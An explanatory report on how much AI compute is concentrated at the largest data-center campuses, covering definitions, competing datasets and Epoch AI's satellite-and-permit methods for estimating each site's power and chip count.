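# How much frontier AI training compute sits at the largest campuses?

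## What does "the share of frontier training compute at the largest campuses" mean?

The share of frontier training compute at the largest campuses is the portion of the compute behind the most advanced ("frontier") AI models that sits at a small number of sites, such as the ten or twenty largest. Companies train and run these models on specialised chips, which they install in data centers by the hundred thousand. "Compute" is the calculating capacity of those chips, and a "campus" is a data center, or a group of neighbouring ones, under a common owner or operator. The largest campuses draw as much electricity as a city. Nobody publishes the share. Companies disclose some of the data, and outside researchers, mainly the research group Epoch AI, estimate the rest from satellite images, permits and chip sales. "Frontier training compute" could mean all the AI chips in the world, the chips that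 leading developers use, or only the chips that are training a model, so the same campus can make up 6 percent of the total under one definition and 16 percent under another.

Several groups want this number. Forecasters base projections of AI progress on compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, divides a leading company's future compute among training runs, experiments, synthetic data and customers. Regulators in several countries impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States restricts chip exports to China, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes. Very large sites are a problem for security planners because thousands of people build them and their cooling equipment is visible from space, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Investors watch construction at the big sites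 for early evidence of how fast capacity is growing.

### Chips, clusters and campuses

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. Operators stack the chips in cabinets called racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times the power of a rack in an ordinary data center.

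A cluster is a set of chips joined by fast network links so they can work together on one computation. A campus is defined by location and ownership. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, with a shared hardware owner or facility operator, that run hardware specialised for AI. As a rule of thumb, "near" means less than 10 km apart. The buildings may not share a network, so one campus can contain several clusters. A company could also join distant campuses by fiber-optic cable and train one model across them.

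Brand names are a poor guide to what counts as one campus. Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to supply Anthropic with computing, spans more than one data center, and Stargate is a wider project that includes the campus at Abilene, Texas. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are both in Memphis, but Epoch's database lists them as two sites, and merging them would change the top ten.

### One set of chips, several jobs

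Training is the process by which a model learns patterns from data. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes its two main stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A recent frontier run takes around 10^26 FLOP, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, though Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer.

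Inference means running a finished model for users. One reply takes roughly 10^14 operations, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

A third use of compute comes before the run that produces a named model. Developers do trial runs at various scales, generate synthetic data, test ideas, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, group all of this with the final training runs as research and development (R&D).

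The same hardware can do all three jobs. In 2024 OpenAI trained its models, ran its experiments and served its customers from data centers that Microsoft owned, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending. xAI (now SpaceXAI) used Colossus 1, in Memphis, to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents (a unit explained below), to Anthropic. An observer couldn't tell from the buildings what Anthropic runs there.

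Some chips are harder to switch between training and inference. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models inside their own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may lack operational control over that capacity and so could not move it to research. Training and inference also partly overlap, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to produce attempts, which is the same process as inference but is done to train the model.

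### Counting different chips in one unit

A Blackwell GPU does far more arithmetic per second than an older chip, so a bare count of chips says little. Epoch converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second, so one million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. "Dense" means that the peak excludes any speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic and that most work cannot use. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 includes that speedup, so it is twice as high. "Eight-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses that format because the major labs now train with it and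 it is also common in inference. Another precision would usually give similar ratios between chips.

A campus's size in H100e is the rate at which it can compute, so it is a poor guide to the total amount of training done there. Colossus 2, the largest site by compute, has about 1.1 million H100e, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second at peak. At that speed, it would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 13 hours. Real runs fall well short of peak, but even at an illustrative 30 percent of peak, the run would take less than two days. In practice, developers do not devote a whole campus to one short run.

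H100e measures processing performance on paper, so it omits other things that matter, including memory and networking. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, treats the two as equal in processing performance, so each counts as one H100e, even though the H200 is better at inference. A cluster also needs fast links between its chips to be useful for large training runs, but its H100e figure would be the same with slow ones.

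These gaps could bias a share as well as make it less precise. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips therefore seem to be better at inference than their H100e rating implies. If the largest campuses have newer chips than the rest of the world, their share of inference capacity is higher than their share of H100e.

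### Three measures of power

Much of the evidence about campuses comes in megawatts, and a figure in megawatts can mean any of three things.

IT power is the peak power available to the computing equipment: servers, network gear and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overheads, usually 20 to 50 percent more. When two buildings were operating at Abilene, which Oracle equips and OpenAI uses, Epoch put the site at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. Both figures are capacities, and average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of them because equipment sits idle at times and needs maintenance. Across the 96 sites in Epoch's database, IT power totals 15.1 GW and facility power totals 19.6 GW, which would imply an average facility draw of very roughly 12 to 16 GW.

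Dividing a campus's facility power by a total measured in IT power overstates the campus's share by a fifth or more. This mistake is easy to make because companies often don't say which measure they are using. For example, OpenAI disclosed a fleet of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 without specifying the measure, and Epoch AI estimated a 90 percent chance that it was IT power.

Power is also an imperfect stand-in for compute. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest site by IT power, at 1,037 MW. By compute it ranks third, with 818,000 H100e, behind Colossus 2 (1,112,000 H100e from 946 MW) and Abilene (1,019,000 H100e from 824 MW). Abilene gets over 50% more compute per megawatt than New Carlisle. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which fill much of New Carlisle, do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The top ten's share of megawatts therefore differs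 from their share of H100e, which is the measure of compute. Epoch estimates both figures from evidence such as cooling fans and permits.

### The share as a fraction

With the units fixed, the share is simple to write down:

top-ten share = H100e operating at the ten largest known campuses ÷ total H100e

The top-twenty share uses the twenty largest campuses instead of the ten largest. The word "known" is a significant restriction, since Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

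Most of the disagreement is about the total. Take an imaginary campus of one million H100e at the end of 2025.

The broadest total is the world stock of AI compute, whatever its use. Epoch AI estimates it from chip makers' sales, which came to about 20 million H100e by that date. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running, assuming chips start work one quarter after delivery. The imaginary campus has 5 percent of the compute sold and 6 percent of the compute deployed. The world stock includes much compute that is unrelated to frontier models, such as compute for the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, or for biology and robotics models.

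A narrower total is the compute that frontier developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its estimates are based on the developers' disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large sites. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e for the end of 2025. The imaginary campus would be 16 percent of that total, provided that the five developers use the whole campus.

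That proviso changes both the numerator and the denominator. Chips that other customers use at a large campus count toward the share of world stock but not toward this share. Neither ownership nor location is enough to identify the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while Google and Meta give their frontier labs only part of the vast fleets they own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) warns that customers use many systems remotely through cloud services. Epoch's database names a user for 71 of its 96 sites, with varying confidence.

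The narrowest total, and the most natural reading of "training compute", is the compute that trains frontier models. Nobody estimates it directly for the five developers together, but there is evidence on spending at a few companies. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings made the calculation possible. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year and another $1.8 billion or so on inference, so final runs were about 7 percent of its total compute spending. Their share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

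Suppose, for illustration, that the 7 percent figure applied to all five developers at the end of 2025. Their training compute would total about 430,000 H100e, less than half of the imaginary campus's capacity. Dividing the campus's full capacity by that total would give a "share" of more than 200 percent, so the numerator here must include only the compute used for training. The result also depends heavily on what counts as training. If experiments and synthetic data are included, OpenAI's training proportion for 2024 rises from 7 percent to nearly three-quarters.

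Developers could clear up most of this, since they know what their chips are doing, but they rarely disclose the split. Anthropic has started to do so. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, one of which is the allocation of compute, and reports them for the company. Estimating a training share for the five developers as a group still means taking one of the two wider totals and assuming how much of it goes to training.

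## Who has counted the clusters, and what did each count include?

The oldest public count of very large computers is the Top500 list, which has come out twice a year since 1993. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and the organisers rank them by speed on Linpack, a test in which a computer solves a huge system of linear equations. Most clusters that companies use for AI are not on the list.

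Companies have little reason to take part, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Running Linpack would take a machine and its engineers away from training or customers, and competitors would learn from the result how big the company's system is. Linpack is also a poor test of AI hardware because it requires 64-bit numbers, whereas AI models mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. For example, Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Linpack scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no GPUs.

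Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 list in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. A Chinese machine took first place again in June 2026, when LineShine, in Shenzhen, scored 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second (TOP500, 2026). It has about 45,000 general-purpose processors and no AI accelerators.

In November 2026 only 27 new machines joined the list, the fewest in its history, although demand for advanced computing hardware was at a record high. The organisers attribute this to growth moving to "AI factories", according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report (翁, 2026). By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a list that lacks most of their machines misses a large part of the total.

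### A dataset of 500 AI supercomputers

In April 2025 Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim published *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to sit on one campus and contain chips suited to training large models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. On the date it began operating, it also needed at least 1 percent of the leading AI supercomputer's peak performance. This threshold rose as the leading system's performance increased. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 H100e by March 2025.

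The researchers considered other boundaries, such as a single building or a fixed distance of a few miles, but chose the campus because public reports rarely give a system's exact position or describe its network. In 20 cases, they still could not tell whether a reported system was spread over several campuses.

The researchers found the systems mainly by searching the web. A program ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and other searches covered the world country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the names and chip counts of any systems on those pages. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They also took systems from the Top500, from Epoch's database of notable AI models and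 from a marketplace for renting GPUs, and two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

To measure trends among leading systems, the team used only the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they came online. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and better chips contributed about equally to this growth, each by a factor of 1.6 a year. Power requirements and hardware costs both doubled roughly every year.

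In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 GPUs and needed 13 MW of power. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, now called Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 MW and had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Its performance was more than 50 times Summit's.

Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The researchers thought the real shift might be even larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. About 75 percent of the performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China.

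The team also compared the leading systems with the largest training runs and found that, throughout the period, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance those runs needed, assuming the runs achieved 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. The comparison leaves out the experiments that come before such a run. Despite this spare capacity, Google reportedly spread its Gemini 1.0 run over several sites, and OpenAI reportedly did the same for GPT-4.5. A single campus is therefore an imperfect unit for counting training compute.

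The researchers calculated that the leading system would reach 1 million H100e in June 2027 if the trends continued. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 had passed that mark by November 2026.

### Why the dataset cannot give a top-ten share

To find out how much they had missed, the researchers compared their totals with public estimates of chip production. The supercomputers they listed as operating contained about 1.2 million AI chips, out of an estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million produced. A second comparison, with the reported holdings of eight large companies, gave coverage of 14 to 16 percent. They concluded that the dataset covered between 10 and 20 percent of all AI supercomputer capacity.

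The dataset's coverage varied widely by chip and by owner. It included 20 to 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Nvidia's customers sometimes announce their purchases, and Nvidia has an interest in publicising them. Google used its TPUs in its own data centers and had little reason to describe more than a few. The dataset included 43 percent of Meta's H100s, about 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's.

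The dataset also covered frontier developers only partly. For about half of the 25 largest known training runs, it included a system that the developer used, or could plausibly have used, to train the model. It included no such system for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This makes the dataset unsuitable for working out the top ten's share of the world's AI compute. The American systems in the dataset had 850,000 H100e, about three-quarters of the total, so the whole dataset had roughly 1.1 million. Colossus, with 200,000 H100e, made up about 18 percent of that. But if the dataset held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, Colossus had about 2 to 4 percent of the world's.

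Replacing the dataset's total with an estimate from chip sales would correct the denominator but not the numerator, which includes only the ten largest systems that appear in public reports. A Google campus full of TPUs could have belonged in the top ten without anyone outside the company knowing, so the combined compute of the ten listed systems is best treated as a minimum for the true top ten.

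The sample also wasn't random, so one could not simply scale up the results as a pollster would. Companies may announce their biggest clusters but not their smaller ones, which would over-represent big systems. The researchers warned that a single additional system could noticeably change the distribution, so they did not publish shares by company. They considered the shares by country and sector more robust, because the shift from public to private ownership was large and they could check the country figures against other data.

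Epoch AI took over the dataset, first as "AI Supercomputers" and then as "GPU Clusters". According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a cluster gets a new record whenever an upgrade raises its performance by more than 20 percent or replaces most of its chips, so adding up every row can count the same cluster several times. The dataset also includes planned clusters, labeled separately. In the April 2025 version, planned systems accounted for about 920,000 H100s, compared with 830,000 H100s and H200s in running systems, so including them could have more than doubled the total.

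Epoch last updated GPU Clusters in March 2026. Epoch AI now marks it as deprecated and sends visitors to a newer database of campuses.

### Counting from satellite images and permits

Epoch launched that database, then called the Frontier Data Centers Hub, on 4 November 2025. The older dataset relied mainly on what companies and journalists had reported. For the new one, Epoch's researchers estimate each site's power and compute from satellite images and the permits that builders file with local governments.

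Many first leads still come from news and company announcements, but researchers can also find campuses that nobody has announced. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives several examples. After The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of Madison County and recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. The data firm Aterio had reported another campus, Goodnight, in Texas.

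The first version of the Frontier Data Centers Hub covered 13 campuses, all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), they had about 2.5 million H100e, or around 15 percent of what chip makers had delivered worldwide. That was more than twice the total in the older dataset eight months earlier. Better detection explains only part of the difference, because companies had also installed many chips in those months.

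The database then grew quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites on 4 August 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 on 16 September and put its coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute. By late November, the database had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Some of the additions were new campuses, but others had been running for a while before Epoch added them, so the database's growth is not evidence that compute is becoming more or less concentrated.

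Epoch gives priority to the largest sites in its database, which suits estimating the top ten's share of compute, but it sets a lower bar outside the United States to make the coverage more balanced. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, which could exclude an older campus that has since been filled with AI chips. It includes a planned campus only if construction has started and Epoch thinks the project has a significant chance of completion. Each entry has a timeline, so users can separate the buildings that are running from those that aren't yet.

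Several kinds of site remain hard to see. Epoch acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Including them would lower the largest campuses' share of the total but wouldn't change which campuses are in the top ten. Missing a large site would be more serious. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Coverage of China is also weak. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that when Epoch had 86 sites, only three were Chinese.

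### Commercial trackers

Businesses that serve investors, builders and equipment makers have their own counts, most of which are private. Most trackers now measure data centers in megawatts. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the best available way to rank them in 2010 was by floor space, and the largest building was a 1.1-million-square-foot site in Chicago.

The research firm SemiAnalysis sells what may be the most detailed tracker for AI, the *Datacenter Industry Model*. It included more than 3,000 facilities in April 2024 and now includes more than 5,000. The model gives figures for IT power from 2017 to 2032, with the later years as forecasts. SemiAnalysis' analysts use property records, permits, satellite images and public-records requests, and check the capacity they find against shipments of AI chips.

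For OpenAI and Anthropic, SemiAnalysis also splits compute between training and inference, building by building. That would be close to a direct count of training compute for two of the five frontier developers. Outsiders can't easily check it, because subscribers receive the figures in a private Excel workbook. SemiAnalysis names the kinds of evidence it uses but does not publish the reasoning behind each building's split.

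Synergy Research Group publishes quarterly reports on hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities of companies such as Amazon and Google. datacenterHawk and DC Byte compare regional markets. These sources are useful for following construction, but a data center's megawatts can power ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so a total for the whole industry would be too large a denominator for a share of AI compute.

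### Planned capacity and operating capacity

Some of the largest published figures describe data centers that do not exist yet. The online outlet Aigazine reported that Michael Thomas, of the data firm Cleanview, assembled a list of more than 500 planned US data centers with a combined capacity of about 125 GW. His team started from state air-quality permits, which nearly every data center needs for its backup diesel generators, and checked them against developers' websites and financial filings. The total is eight times the IT power in Epoch's database, but it counts planned capacity at data centers of all kinds.

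A count of construction sites gives a much smaller number. Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, put the capacity under construction worldwide at just over 23 GW across 831 sites at the end of September 2025. That figure includes data centers unrelated to AI.

In 2026 this difference led to a public dispute. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated that about 12 GW of US data-center capacity was due to be added that year but only about 5 GW was under construction. News outlets turned this into the claim that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis, that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. They argued that Sightline had mostly tracked large, publicly announced projects,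 many of which were never likely to open in 2026.

SemiAnalysis sells a competing product, and readers can't inspect the full data behind its reply. But its examples show how announcements can mislead. Cloudburst, a developer in Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus with a first phase of only 50 MW. Some public trackers listed all 1.2 GW for 2026. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025, but about 25 MW was running by mid-December.

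Requests for grid connections are an even weaker guide. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, while the state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for over 87 percent of the requested capacity.

The main counts differ as follows:

| Count | What it measures | Main method | Access | Treatment of planned capacity |
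|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 | Linpack speed of a machine | Owners submit results | Free | Excluded |
| GPU Clusters, from Epoch AI (retired) | Peak performance of a cluster | Web searches and public reports | Free, with anonymised Chinese entries | Included under a separate label |
| Campus database, from Epoch AI | IT power and H100e of a campus | Satellite images, permits and disclosures | Free | Included once construction starts, with dates |
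| Industry model, from SemiAnalysis | IT power of a facility | Records, permits and satellite images | Paid | Forecast to 2032 |
| Cleanview's list, via Aigazine | Power of a data center | Air-quality permits | Shared by its creator | Planned sites only |

Epoch's two datasets are the only public site-by-site estimates of AI compute, and only the campus database is still up to date. Any top-ten share that outsiders can check therefore depends heavily on that database.

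### How one campus can rank first, second, third and fourth

Different rankings in 2026 put Amazon's New Carlisle campus first, second, third and fourth. SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth among the largest AI data centers in a video released around the start of the year, but Epoch's timeline showed it as the first campus to reach 1 GW, as Data Center Richness noted.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one entry. SemiAnalysis ranked groups of campuses that a company can link with fast networks to train a single model. Its top two entries were Google clusters, one around Omaha, Nebraska, and extending to Council Bluffs, Iowa, and the other around Columbus, Ohio. Under Epoch's 10 km rule of thumb, the campuses in such a cluster would normally count as separate sites. A cluster's total capacity can also include power that isn't for AI. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus cluster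 had over 1 GW of capacity, of which only about 500 MW was for AI.

New Carlisle's rank by IT power also changed within Epoch AI's database, from first earlier in November 2026 to second by the end of the month. Colossus 2 overtook it after Epoch raised that campus's power figure by 300 MW, to 1,246 MW, and its compute figure by about a third, to 1.475 million H100e. New Carlisle's own power figure did not change, and it ranked third by compute both times.

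Most of these differences would not affect a top-ten share, because the sum stays the same when two campuses in the top ten swap places. Where a count draws campus boundaries matters more. If Epoch merged Google's campuses around Omaha into one entry, that entry would combine their compute, and any extra top-ten places they had held would go to the next-largest campuses. The top-ten share could then rise even if no chips were added.

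## How are a campus's power and chips estimated from outside?

Outsiders can often estimate an AI data center's power and chip count by counting the fans on its cooling equipment, which usually stands beside the building or on its roof. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so Epoch AI estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, converts that into IT power, and converts IT power into a number of chips. Where a company has published its chip count, Epoch can also calculate power from the chips and compare the result with its cooling-based estimate.

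In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who later helped build the dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, concedes that satellite images cannot show GPUs but argues that the images can still support broad estimates of capacity. The report's author had helped annotate images for Epoch's database, so the report is not an outside review of the method.

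### Finding a site and dating its buildings

Amazon's buildings in Mississippi were found by searching satellite images. When such a search fails, Epoch's researchers use AI tools to look for a document with an exact address. From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These clues vary by country. American substations usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it.

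Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent but coarse, with each pixel covering ten metres of ground. They can show when builders clear the land and put up a roof. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch needs pixels of 30 cm or less, which means buying images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. These cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and clouds can obscure the site. Epoch sometimes adds video and thermal images from drones.

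A count of operating compute depends on when the chips in a building start running, which is much harder to date than the roof. At Abilene, an image from 26 September 2025 showed many cars parked neatly beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. OpenAI had said that Oracle began delivering racks in June, and Epoch AI thought three months was long enough to install about 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) therefore dates the start of operations in Building 1 to late September. For Building 2, it uses 24 December, the expected completion date for the data halls in a state filing.

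Working cooling equipment is more direct evidence. In January 2026, water vapor was rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of two Google buildings in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Epoch AI concluded that both buildings were running close to full capacity (*Google Council Bluffs (East)*, 2026). Satellite images can also show moving fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan appears with colored "ghosts" around it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used these ghosts as evidence that Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia were running.

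Without such signs, Epoch uses typical construction times. One rule of thumb is that a building opens five months after its roof is complete. For the two newest buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, Epoch added another four months because the surrounding equipment was unfinished, which gave an estimated opening date of 19 October 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) adds 132,000 H100e to the campus's operating total from that date.

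Such dates can be wrong by weeks or months. Epoch AI had expected Abilene's third and fourth buildings to be running by 1 April 2026. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the campus, which was only enough for the first two buildings, so Epoch's timeline had shown about twice the actual operating capacity for three weeks. Epoch then moved the date to late May (*Changelog*, 2026).

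Oracle gave a clearer figure in September, when its executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. Epoch took "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch assumed they would take as long to finish as Building 3 had, and dated them to 1 November. A quarter of Abilene's listed compute depends on that assumption.

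Company statements also need checking. Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its press release would have dated the visible steelwork months too early.

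### Reading the permits

Applications for air-quality permits list how many backup diesel generators a site has and the power of each. Operators often install enough backup to cover a site's peak demand, so the generators' total power gives a rough estimate of facility power. This estimate would be too low where backup falls well short of peak demand, as is increasingly the case at the largest AI campuses.

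Permit applications can cover much more than generators. The one for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints, and a draft permit for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, gives details of the cooling towers. Permits also help estimate the power of buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch took its figure for New Carlisle's next 14 buildings from an air-quality permit filed in May 2026. Local governments differ in what they publish, though, and in many countries such documents are hard to find.

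A permit records what a company may build, which can differ from what it has built. SpaceXAI powers Colossus 2 from gas turbines at Southaven, just across the state border in Mississippi. In March 2026 the Mississippi regulator approved 41 permanent turbines there, totaling about 1.2 GW. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* found that the company had installed none of them by mid-May. Cleanview instead counted 59 temporary turbines in satellite images, which could most likely generate about 1.3 GW, close to the permitted total. The regulator treats these as exempt from permits for up to a year because they sit on trailers.

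The regulator counted 46 temporary turbines some weeks before Cleanview made its count. The company may have installed more in the meantime, or one of the counts may be wrong.

### From fans to IT power

Epoch fitted a statistical cooling model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans and its floor space. Different equipment needs different versions of the model, because an air-cooled chiller has many small fans while a cooling tower has a few much larger ones.

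The model gives the capacity of one unit. Two formulas then turn it into the power of the building:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must remove along with the computers' heat. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total power to its IT power, usually averaged over a year. Epoch uses a peak value because it is estimating capacity, and cooling needs the most power on hot days. Without better information, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. Google's yearly average across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025.

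One of Google's buildings in Omaha is a good test of the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From those features the model estimates that the towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat, or about 30 MW each. The draft permit gives their capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

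144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which is strong evidence that the model can estimate the capacity of this kind of tower.

It does not support the next step, from cooling to IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch must have used something besides the formula. Spare towers could explain part of the gap. Google's buildings in Council Bluffs also have seven towers and 79 MW each, and Epoch treated five towers giving off vapor as a sign of nearly full operation. But five towers of the Omaha type could remove about 150 MW of heat. If the formula were right and the listing wrong, the Omaha campus would have more than twice its listed power.

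The model also fails if the researchers misidentify the cooling. An evaporative tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water. A dry cooler only blows air over pipes or fins, so it needs more fan area for the same heat. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, uses photographs to match the facility to a 450 MW project and notes that dry cooling serves more than 90 percent of it. Epoch's researchers could spot the mistake because 1.5 GW was far too much for a building of that size, but a misidentification that gave a believable number would be harder to catch.

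Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans to count, so Epoch lists the cooling at New Carlisle as "Unknown" and instead estimates the campus's power and chips from regulatory filings, satellite images, the efficiency of Amazon's chips and reports by others. In October 2025, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch judged this consistent with the seven buildings it had already marked as operating, with 398 MW and 300,000 H100e. Epoch expects Amazon's design to become less practical as companies fit more power into the same space.

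### From IT power to chips

The chips use only part of a data center's IT power. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network links, and other equipment connects and manages the servers. Epoch AI estimates these extras from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, its 72-GPU rack. At peak, the servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, and all the IT equipment together needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. Multiplying 1.53 by 1.14 gives 1.74:

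chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

For other Nvidia servers, Epoch calculates the first multiplier from the data sheet. For servers from other companies, such as Google and Amazon, it uses 1.74, assuming that these servers divide their power much as Nvidia's do.

Take a building with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1.2 kW and perform at 2.5 H100e each, roughly the figures for Nvidia's B200:

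100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

48,000 × 2.5 H100e ≈ 120,000 H100e

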